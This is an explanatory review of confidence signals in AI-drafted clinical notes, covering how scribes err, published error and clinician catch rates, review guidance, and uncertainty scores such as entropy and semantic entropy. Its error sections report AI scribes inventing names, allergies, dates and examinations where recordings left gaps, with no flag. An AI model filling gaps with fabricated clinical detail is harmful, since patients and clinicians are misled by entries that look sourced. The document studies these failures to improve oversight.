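# Confidence signals in AI-drafted clinical notes: do they help clinicians target review?

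## What is a confidence signal in an AI-drafted clinical note?

An AI scribe is software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes part of the patient's record. A confidence signal is any number, colour or wording that indicates to the clinician how likely a passage of the draft is to be right. It is meant to direct the clinician's attention. A clinician with two minutes to review a thirty-sentence note cannot check every line against the recording, but could check the three most doubtful ones.

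Language models also draft discharge summaries and imaging reports, and the same idea applies there. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis describe a progression from people leading documentation, through the current mix of human and AI work, to systems that write notes on their own and prompt for human input only in exceptional cases. Such a system would need a reliable way to recognise those cases.

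### From the recording to the signature

The clinicians in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe on pediatric provider documentation* recorded visits on their own phones. The phone sent the encrypted recording to a cloud server, where speech-recognition software produced a transcript and a language model turned it into a progress note. The clinician then edited the note in a web portal. Commercial products differ in detail but share this sequence, according to Kuhn (2026) in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. Each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, so an early mistake can remain in the signed note.

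The microphone picks up only what people say aloud. If the doctor listens to a chest in silence, or the patient points to where it hurts, the recording doesn't capture it.

Speech recognition then picks the words that best fit the sound. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, the drug pantoprazole came out as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. The software also has to work out who spoke. When it gets this wrong, a doctor's question can become a patient's statement or, in an example from *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), a symptom reported by the patient can become the clinician's finding. Many such errors don't reach the note. In a simulated test of five products that Kuhn tabulates, 19.5% of transcript errors did.

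Next, the language model writes the draft one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It works from the transcript, a template and sometimes background from the patient's record. The scribe service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, accepts up to 10 KB of this background text, according to its guide, *Ambient documentation*. At this stage the model can omit, distort or add material. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded and scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, the note listed an ECG as performed that day, although reception still had to arrange it. In another, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe wrote the brand name of a chemotherapy drug instead.

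The clinician then edits the draft. Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's AI scribe, can show the note and transcript side by side, except on a phone. Clinicians edit the assessment and plan most heavily, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Microsoft warns that a new recording may overwrite text the clinician prepared before the visit. It also warns that editing a section directly in the patient's record breaks that section's link to the scribe, so the clinician then has to copy changes across by hand.

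The clinician's signature is the last safeguard against errors in the draft. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, organisations should ensure that users review and approve every output before it is used further. Any error the clinician misses becomes part of the record and may spread to other documents. For example, AWS's service writes the patient's visit summary from the draft note, not the transcript, so a wrong dose in the note can reappear in the summary.

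### A short note with three errors

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough. On the recording she mentions that penicillin gives her a rash. The doctor thinks she may have pneumonia, plans a chest X-ray and advises up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The scribe produces this invented draft:

> Five days of productive cough and fever. Lungs clear on auscultation. Possible pneumonia; chest X-ray to be arranged. Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily. To return if she becomes breathless.

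The sentence about the lungs is an unsupported claim, meaning that the draft's source (the transcript, recording or patient record from which the software writes) does not back it. People often call such a claim a hallucination, but it may still be true, since only the doctor knows whether they listened and heard nothing unusual. The paracetamol dose is half what the doctor advised, an error that Fox and colleagues found in a real product's note. The missing penicillin allergy is an omission, which means the draft leaves out something important in the source. The allergy is important here because penicillins are a common treatment for pneumonia.

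A flag is a visible mark on a passage that asks the reader to check it. On this note it might look like this:

> Five days of productive cough and fever. **Lungs clear on auscultation.** ⚑ *Check: no examination in the transcript.* Possible pneumonia; chest X-ray to be arranged. Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily. To return if she becomes breathless.

The doctor can confirm the flagged sentence from memory, correct it or delete it. The dose has no flag, and a reader who assumes that everything unflagged is correct will sign the note with the dose unchanged. The missing allergy is harder to catch because there are no words to highlight. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that the clinician has to notice the omission and then reconstruct the missing information from memory. Some information that belongs in a note was never in the recording,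 so comparing the note with the transcript won't recover it.

### Three meanings of uncertainty

Writers on this subject use "uncertainty" for three different things, and the invented note contains all of them.

One confidence signal is based on how widely a language model spreads probability across the possible next tokens. Software can turn these probabilities into a score between 0 and 1, which *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes as the model's probability for the most likely outcome. A high score means that the wording was predictable. After "Paracetamol", a model might put 95% on "500 mg" because that is a common tablet strength, even when the dose is wrong. The score can also be low when no fact is in dispute, since the probability may be split between "cough and fever" and "fever and cough". Speech recognisers also produce confidence scores. AWS's *MedicalScribeTranscriptItem*,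 a reference page for programmers, describes a confidence value between 0 and 1 for words in the transcript. This value concerns what the patient or doctor said, so "penicillin" could score 0.99 in the transcript and still be missing from the note.

Another is how well the source supports a claim. The transcript doesn't mention the lungs, and it contradicts the dose in the draft. One can check this by comparing the two texts, without knowing the model's probabilities. But a fully supported claim can still be false. If the recogniser had misheard the dose, a draft that copied the transcript faithfully would repeat the error.

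The third is the clinician's own doubt. "Possible pneumonia" accurately records what the doctor thought, and a good draft preserves it. Kuhn lists overstated certainty among the errors that arise in drafting, and a note that read simply "Pneumonia" would overstate the doctor's certainty. If software also flags low confidence by writing "possible" into the note, a reader who sees "possible penicillin allergy" cannot tell whether the patient was unsure, the doctor was unsure, or the recording was faint.

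### The forms a signal can take

| Form | On the invented note |
|---|---|
| Score for the whole note | "Confidence 72%", or simply "Review this note" |
| Highlighted word or sentence | The sentence about the lungs shaded amber |
| Verbal hedge | "The lungs appear to have been clear" |
| Source link | A click on the paracetamol sentence opens the doctor's words about two tablets |
| Blank field | "Examination: information not found" |
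| Question to the clinician | "Did you examine the chest?" |

The crudest of these signals is a score for the whole note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to compare a note with its transcript and answer yes or no to whether the note contains at least one factual error that a reviewing clinician should know about. The prompt counts fabricated content, material misrepresentation and conclusions that go beyond the transcript as errors. For the cough note, the right answer is yes, but the doctor still has to search five sentences to find what is wrong.

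Highlights and numbers can be more specific, but their wording and design matter. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, category labels and plain-language indicators because it is unclear how each affects a reader's trust. Hedges are especially imprecise. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated the confidence in one sentence beginning "I cannot confirm" from 25 to 45 out of 100.

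Some products already offer source links. In Abridge's scribe, a clinician can highlight text in the note to see the matching passage of the transcript and play the audio. AWS links every sentence of its summaries to the source and presents the links as a way to build trust. Linking every sentence makes checking quicker, but it doesn't show clinicians which sentences to check first. The links also depend on the source being kept, so it matters that NHS England tells buyers to ask how long a product keeps its audio and transcripts.

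Of the forms in the table, blank fields and questions are best suited to revealing the missing allergy. A template for AWS's service can instruct the model to write "INFORMATION NOT FOUND" where it has no data, and Microsoft's suggestions prompt clinicians to capture items such as temperature or family history. In the notes that Fox and colleagues audited, however, products filled in names and sexes that the recordings did not supply. Nobody counted how often the products left such details blank.

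Two features can be mistaken for confidence signals. The blue background in Dragon Copilot shows that AI wrote a section, but not how uncertain the content is. Microsoft's *The review workflow* explains that the background disappears once the clinician edits. Abridge describes software that detects and rewrites unsupported claims before the clinician opens the draft. This may remove errors, but it gives the clinician no guidance about the ones that remain.

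### How to measure a signal

Suppose that software gives each sentence of the cough note a doubt score, where 1 means almost certainly wrong.

| Sentence | Doubt | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs clear | 0.9 | wrong (unsupported) |
| Possible pneumonia, X-ray | 0.6 | right |
| Cough and fever | 0.3 | right |
| Paracetamol dose | 0.2 | wrong |
| Return if breathless | 0.1 | right |

"Wrong" here includes "unsupported", as it does in much of the research. If the software flags everything above 0.5, it flags two sentences, one of them wrong. **Precision**, the share of flags that mark real errors, is 1 of 2, or 50%. **Recall**, the share of real errors that get a flag, is also 1 of 2. If the missing allergy counts as an error, recall falls to 1 of 3, so a reported recall means little unless the reader knows whether omissions count as errors. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the dose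 would flag four of the five sentences.

**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks wrong passages as more doubtful than right ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. It is usually measured by **AUROC**, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong passage scores as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. In the example, two wrong and three right sentences make six pairs. The lung sentence scores as more doubtful than all three right ones, and the dose sentence scores as more doubtful than only the last, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

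AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, and few sentences in clinical drafts contain one. Fox and colleagues cite an annotation of 12,999 note sentences by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which found 1.47% of them unsupported. If 15 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, a detector that flags 12 of the 15 and only 5% of the rest still raises about 49 false alarms among its 61 flags. **AUPRC** reflects these false alarms because it summarizes precision across all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranked list and average the precision at each real error. In the cough note, the errors rank first and fourth, where precision is 1/1 and 2/4, so the AUPRC is 0.75. Over a long list, guessing scores the share of passages that are wrong, which is 0.4 if two in five are wrong but only 0.015 at the rate in the annotation. An AUPRC of 0.3 could therefore be worse than chance in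 one dataset and twenty times better than chance in another.

**Calibration** is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. If a system assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 claims and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident.

A calibrated score can be useless for choosing what to check. If 15 of 1,000 sentences are wrong and the system marks every sentence "98.5% confident", the score is perfectly calibrated. But because every sentence has the same score, the AUROC is 0.5 and the clinician can't tell where the errors are. If the system instead assigns a doubt of 0.02 to each wrong sentence and 0.01 to each right one, it is badly calibrated, since it puts 98% confidence on false statements, yet sorting by doubt places the 15 errors first. Calibration matters more when someone wants to use the number itself, for example to decide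 that a passage needs no check.

### What has to hold for a signal to help

None of these measures involves a reader. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long chatbot answers, describes how readers have to locate uncertainty, evaluate it and respond to it. Applied to a clinical note, this means a signal helps only if it finds errors, the clinician corrects the flagged passage rather than just glancing at the flag, and the checking of unmarked text doesn't get so much worse that the gain is lost. Checking unmarked text less carefully because of the signal is a form of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs.

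Some invented numbers show how the conditions interact. A batch of notes contains 100 errors, and clinicians without flags catch 50. Software flags 40 of the errors, and clinicians correct 36 of those. If they go on catching half of the other 60, the total rises to 66. If the absence of a flag reassures them and they catch only one in five, the total is 48, and the flags have done harm. In general, let *f* be the share of errors that the software flags, *a* the share of flagged errors that clinicians correct, *u* the share of unflagged errors that they still catch, and *b* the share they would have caught with no flags at all. More errors get corrected only if

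*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *u* > *b*.

With the numbers above, *u* must stay over about 23%. A test of the software alone can estimate *f*. The other three quantities depend on people, so estimating them requires experiments with readers.

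## What goes wrong in the drafts, and how much do clinicians catch on their own?

How much flags can help depends on how many errors the drafts contain and on *b*, the share that clinicians catch without flags. Several groups have counted the errors, but fewer have measured what clinicians catch, and one of the few experiments used drafted replies to patients' messages, not visit notes.

### Errors in 565 test notes

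Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, UK clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were US outpatient encounters. The researchers wrote the remaining 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle.

AI models found and checked the errors. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of mistake and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they could justify rejecting, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes (95% confidence interval 27.0%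 to 35.6%).

The 618 findings include repeats, because two searches could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that they represent about 265 distinct errors. The five largest groups were these:

| Error group | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen, which the patient takes for period pain, becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody mentioned |
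| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | A patient who gives his name as John Smith becomes a 32-year-old woman |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis; the note has the advice but no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | Pain that started "yesterday" begins on August 9, 2026 |
| Invented examination | 42 | 10 | The note of a telephone call contains a physical examination describing a rash |

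All the missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, and all the invented dates and examinations in the table came from Scribes B and C. Less common errors included plans recorded as already carried out. For instance, when a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, Scribe C's note listed both as prescribed.

Many of these errors arose where the recording left a gap. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so the entry could lead someone to withhold it wrongly. Fox and colleagues found that in every verified finding about identity, the product likewise invented a detail where it could have flagged a gap. The clinician would have asked about a blank, but an invented name or allergy looks exactly like one the patient supplied. The researchers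 expect clinicians to easily overlook such details, though they did not test this.

One mistake fitted none of the published categories. A doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately took it back and said they would brace the arm instead. Notes from two products recorded the splint as fitted. A reader who searched the transcript for "thumb" would have found apparent support for the error. All eleven findings of this kind came from that single consultation, so they illustrate the mistake but can't show how often it happens.

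Fox and colleagues also classed 476 of the 617 findings as critical, meaning that the error would plausibly change clinical action or safety. The earlier steps had already removed most of the minor errors, so this proportion of about three quarters doesn't apply to all scribe errors.

### Why 31.3% is a rate for test recordings

No real patients took part, and none of the products had access to a patient record. A scribe connected to a hospital's record system would usually know the patient's name, sex and visit date. If invented identities are not counted as errors, the share of notes with a verified error falls to 27.3%. If invented dates are also not counted, it falls to 24.8%. The 24.8% figure is still not an estimate for live care, because it assumes that a record would prevent every error in those two groups and cause no new ones.

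Other features of the test could push the rate the other way, because real consultations are longer and messier than acted ones and cover more specialties. The overall rate also depends on the mix of recordings. Fox and colleagues found verified errors in 43.4% of notes from the acted UK consultations, 28.3% of those from the US encounters and less than 20% of those from the scripts they wrote themselves.

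A different mix of products would also change the overall error rate. Scribe A wrote two notes for each consultation, half of the total, and 21.3% of its notes had verified errors, compared with 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. But A received written transcripts while B and C received replayed audio, so A could not make speech-recognition errors. The researchers decline to rank the products, partly for this reason.

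The count also depends on how strict the reviewing models' instructions are. With a more lenient instruction, one model flagged something to correct in 96.5% of a sample of the notes, compared with 27.8% for the original procedure.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the models had accepted. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly everything the models proposed was a real error or that clinicians tend to accept a flag when asked to check it. The second possibility matters for any flagging system because a clinician who accepts every flag will also change passages that were correct.

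Clinicians also don't always agree on what counts as a genuine error. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real, and their agreement was only fair (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### What physicians noticed in their own notes

At UC Davis Health, 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe used it to create 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports their ratings of 356 of these drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, they found that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included something said during the visit.

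The physicians rated most errors as mild or moderate, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have contained an error this serious. This estimate is rough because the physicians were early adopters and most rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for.

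Because the raters had been in the room for these real visits, they could recognise errors that a transcript alone would not reveal, such as a wrong finding from an examination done without speaking. They typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit. Each rater judged omissions by what they would have included if they had written the note themselves. Errors that the physicians overlooked were not counted. The UC Davis figures are therefore rates of errors that physicians noticed when asked to look for them in a survey, and the true rates may be higher.

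### Counting by the sentence

The lowest published figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which counted sentences. The study generated 450 notes, one for each of 25 acted primary care consultations under each of 18 experimental set-ups. The consultations came from the same collection as Fox's UK recordings. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

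The doctors found no support in the transcript for 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (the 1.47% mentioned earlier). They also marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as clinically relevant but missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, which applied to 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions. Because omissions were much more common, there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84), and highlighting would not reveal any of those major omissions.

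The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. When Asgari and colleagues had the model extract separate facts from the transcript before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under a simpler prompt. A later version of the prompt reduced the number to 1. A clinic using only one of these set-ups would have seen a different rate from the average. Fox and colleagues describe the study as vendor-affiliated.

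### Why the rates don't compare

| Study | Material | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Test consultations, three products | AI models with the transcript | 31.3% of notes had a verified error |
| Taylor | Real visits, one product | The physician who saw the patient | 18% of notes had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination |
| Asgari and colleagues | Acted consultations, 18 set-ups | Two doctors with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences unsupported, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |

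Most of the gap in this table between the Fox census (about 30%) and the drafts Asgari and colleagues studied (1.47%) arises because the first rate is a share of notes and the second is a share of sentences. The Asgari notes averaged 29 sentences, so 1.47% of sentences works out at 0.42 unsupported sentences per note. If those sentences were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The real share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same notes, but the two rates can still describe drafts of similar quality.

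The judges also applied different standards. Fox and colleagues told their models to reject any arguable finding, which removes many omissions because whether a fact belonged in the note is usually a matter of judgement. Omissions make up 23.1% of their verified findings, while human reviewers in earlier audits put the share between 54% and 86%. Fox and colleagues also counted the share of notes with at least one omission, as the UC Davis physicians did, and found 15.4%, close to the 18% at UC Davis. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that either figure is right, because the products, consultations and judges all differed.

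Across medical summarisation more widely, reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. A hospital can't infer its product's hallucination rate from that range, so it would have to measure the rate on its own visits and state what it counted as a hallucination.

Notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the average human-written note has at least one error and four omissions. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues describe, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes and in 20% of physician-written notes from the same encounters. The Fox census has no human-written notes, so it can't show whether AI scribes made the record worse. This matters less for the question of flags, because a clinician who signs an AI draft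 has to find its errors even if a human-written note would have had more.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Fox and colleagues did not measure what a signing clinician would have caught, and they call such a study the obvious next step. The closest evidence concerns replies to the messages that patients send their doctors through online portals. A language model can draft these replies for a physician to edit and send. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this task.

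The 20 primary care physicians in the experiment came from 13 clinics of one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a harmful omission. The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits had corrected these errors by the time the replies were ready to send.

On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each of the four, so the failures did not come from one unusually subtle error. In the accompanying survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

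If clinicians also caught only a third of the errors in visit notes on their own, flags could more easily improve on unaided review. In the earlier example of 100 errors, clinicians would catch 33 without flags, instead of 50. With flags, they corrected 36 of the flagged errors, which would be a small gain over 33 even if they caught no unflagged ones.

The message experiment is weak evidence about how often clinicians catch errors in notes. It used only four faulty drafts and 20 physicians, and different errors might have given a very different result. The task also differs. A physician answering a message relies on the patient's text and the record, while a physician signing a visit note remembers the visit and may notice at once that the scribe recorded the wrong knee. But notes are usually longer than messages, and a tired clinician at the end of a clinic may remember the morning's patients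 poorly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the catch rate for notes is higher or lower.

Clinicians may also treat drafts differently in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in pilots of AI-drafted replies used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. A physician who ignores a faulty draft and writes a new reply avoids the error without detecting it, so fewer faulty drafts might reach patients than the simulation suggests.

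### What clinicians change before signing

Clinicians' edits offer indirect evidence about how they review notes in live care. In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor recorded how many words physicians changed in 960 draft notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Taylor suggests that hospitals monitor the share of unedited notes to detect changes in vigilance. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, but the share is hard to interpret on its own because a physician may have read an unedited note closely and found nothing to correct. Heavy editing does not prove that a draft contained errors either. The ear, nose and throat surgeons in the pilot gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, but the median share of words changed was 34.4% in the 21 notes from their specialty with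 editing data. The median was 8.3% in family practice, where some drafts got less than full marks. Much of the surgeons' editing presumably reflected preference or added detail.

The content of the edits is more informative than their amount. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from two commercial scribes and 33 specialties. Eight coders classified 713 passages that clinicians had edited. A passage could fall into several categories:

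| What the edit concerned | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Expressed certainty | 4.1% |

Clinicians mostly changed clinical facts. In one of the study's examples, "one pump" of an epilepsy drug became 500 mg. In another, "epilepsy" became the more specific "refractory focal epilepsy", which may have improved a draft that was already right. Guo and colleagues' categories don't separate corrections of errors from additions like this, and the coders agreed with one another only moderately.

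Clinicians also changed how certain the note sounded, for example from "due to" to "likely due to", but these edits were rare. Either the drafts usually conveyed the clinician's doubt correctly, or clinicians seldom noticed when the drafts got it wrong.

The most frequent edits concerned orders, symptoms and medication, which is reassuring because the Fox census found dangerous errors in the same places. At least some clinicians read those parts of the note closely. But the sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, and comparing drafts with final notes can't reveal an error that stayed in both. To estimate the catch rate, researchers would have to know every error in a set of drafts and then check which ones remained in the signed notes.

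### What official guidance expects of the signing clinician

Regulators and health services rely heavily on this final check. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of them specifically about AI scribes or AI-drafted notes, and found that checking by the clinician was the central safeguard in the guidance on scribes. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health, for example, expects clinicians to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete".

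Some of the documents describe what to look for. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care warns of fabricated diagnoses and of treatment steps that the scribe adds or leaves out. A Welsh health board points to reversals such as "does" for "does not". NHS England warns of automation bias. The documents are much less specific about how to check. Atiku found that they differ on how long review should take and what evidence should show that it happened, and that some require review without giving a method. A clinician who skims the draft and one who compares it line by line with the transcript could both claim to have reviewed it.

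Ontario's privacy commissioner goes further than most by requiring software to mark AI-generated content that nobody has reviewed and to prevent its disclosure until someone has. Such a mark could stop an unread note from spreading, but it doesn't show which sentences are likely to be wrong, and it disappears after even a careless review.

In Great Britain, the clinician's check also affects how the law treats the software. According to Fox and colleagues, the medicines and devices regulator does not class an AI scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and that decision depends on the review. The safety of the note and the lighter regulation of the software therefore both rely on the assumption that clinicians check the draft.

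Atiku objects that this treats the word "draft" as a safeguard. Calling the text a draft makes the clinician responsible for its errors but doesn't provide time to find them, an interface that helps, or a way to show that the check took place. Atiku coded the documents alone, and the criticism is an interpretation of them rather than a measurement of clinicians' behavior. The message experiment gives it some support, because most of those physicians could have corrected each faulty draft and did not.

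In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight fails when the person responsible for checking lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. For example, a nurse who finalises a discharge summary may not have seen the conversations with the family that it should be based on. The argument draws on 64 Reddit discussion threads, and its account of AI documentation relies mainly on four of them, so it is better read as a hypothesis than as a finding about hospitals. Atiku and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to make clinicians responsible for checking when the work is manageable and they have the sources and the time. In their view, links from the note to its source would help clinicians in that position, but would not make up for a lack of time.

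Organisations could test whether clinician review works as a safeguard. Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England already requires them to obtain the supplier's error rate and to audit their clinical documentation continually. The supplier's rate describes errors in the drafts, but an audit could also identify the errors that clinicians miss, by comparing signed notes with both the recording and the original draft. The audit would need to be repeated because products change. A health service team in South West England tested several and found errors in summaries from all of them, with accuracy changing as suppliers updated their software.

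## What signs of doubt can be taken from a language model?

Any flag depends on a score that ranks passages by how doubtful they are. Software can get this score from the language model that wrote the draft, using the model's probabilities for each word, the variation between its repeated answers, a confidence figure it writes on request, or its internal activity. A hospital that buys a finished product often cannot access most of these.

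### Token probability and entropy

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. If the chosen token had probability *p*, a simple doubt score is −ln *p*. This is 0.05 for a token at 95% and 2.3 for a token at 10%. Entropy also takes the rejected alternatives into account:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out.

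Software can score a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but long sentences then look doubtful just because they are long. Thirty tokens at 90% each give a product of 4%. Most methods therefore average the logarithms of the probabilities. An average can hide a single wrong number among many predictable words, so some methods score short spans, such as a name or a date, by the highest doubt score of any token in the span.

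The larger problem is the one mentioned earlier, that these scores also reflect choice of wording. Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same drug. Suppose that a model writing the paracetamol sentence in the cough note had these probabilities, treating each name or strength as one token and everything else as a single alternative:

| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
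| Drug name | "paracetamol" 50%, "acetaminophen" 45%, anything else 5% | 0.86 |
| Strength | "500 mg" 95%, anything else 5% | 0.20 |

A flag based on entropy would mark the drug name, even though both versions are correct, and miss the incorrect strength. If the software treated the two names as equivalent and added their probabilities, the entropy of the drug name would also fall to 0.20.

Entropy works less well on long texts than on short answers, which may be because long texts offer many more choices of wording and order. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested entropy on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. It separated wrong from right answers to short trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.84, but the AUROC was 0.71 for names, dates and similar details in long factual texts.

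Token probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. However, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that commercial suppliers often withhold them. Some suppliers may release only the probability of the chosen token, which is enough to calculate −ln *p* but not entropy.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a method that separates meaning from wording. It has three steps:

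1. Run the model several times on the same input, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. They used ten runs.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model can judge.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the full version, semantic entropy is −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in group *c*. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group instead. It needs only the text of the answers, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performed about as well.

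Suppose that software asks the model ten times to write the sentence about paracetamol, and no two answers have exactly the same words:

| Meaning | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One 500 mg tablet up to four times a day | 6 | 0.6 |
| Two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day | 3 | 0.3 |
| One 500 mg tablet when needed, no daily limit given | 1 | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. If the software had treated every wording as a different answer, the entropy would have been ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten answers had given the same dose in different words, that calculation would still have produced 2.30, while the semantic entropy would have been zero.

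The grouping step requires judgement. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate groups and wrongly reported high uncertainty. In a clinical note, "four times a day" and "up to four times a day" could cause the same problem. They belong in the same group only if the difference doesn't matter to the patient.

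Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared scores on medical exam questions and also found semantic entropy the strongest overall.

However, Farquhar and colleagues removed the background passages that came with some of the questions, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Without them, the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. An AI scribe always has the transcript, and many of its errors are departures from it, so the 0.790 result can't be carried over to notes.

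Semantic entropy also detects only one kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues call it confabulation, a wrong and arbitrary answer that may change if the model is run again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy is zero. In the paracetamol example, ten answers that all gave half the advised dose would not be flagged.

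Such repeated mistakes are common, at least on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 questions. For each answer, they sampled three more answers and counted how many agreed with the original. All three agreed in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

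#### Why long notes make sampling expensive

Ten runs take roughly ten times as much computation as one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical method that needs 41% fewer runs on average for the same performance, which would reduce ten runs to about six. Either number may be practical for a single sentence.

A note is harder because it makes many claims. If the model writes the whole note again, it may put the facts in a different order or leave some out, so the software can't compare the versions sentence by sentence. Farquhar and colleagues faced this problem with biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim could answer. The original model then answered each question three times. For each question, the software computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim, then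 averaged the results for all the questions about that claim.

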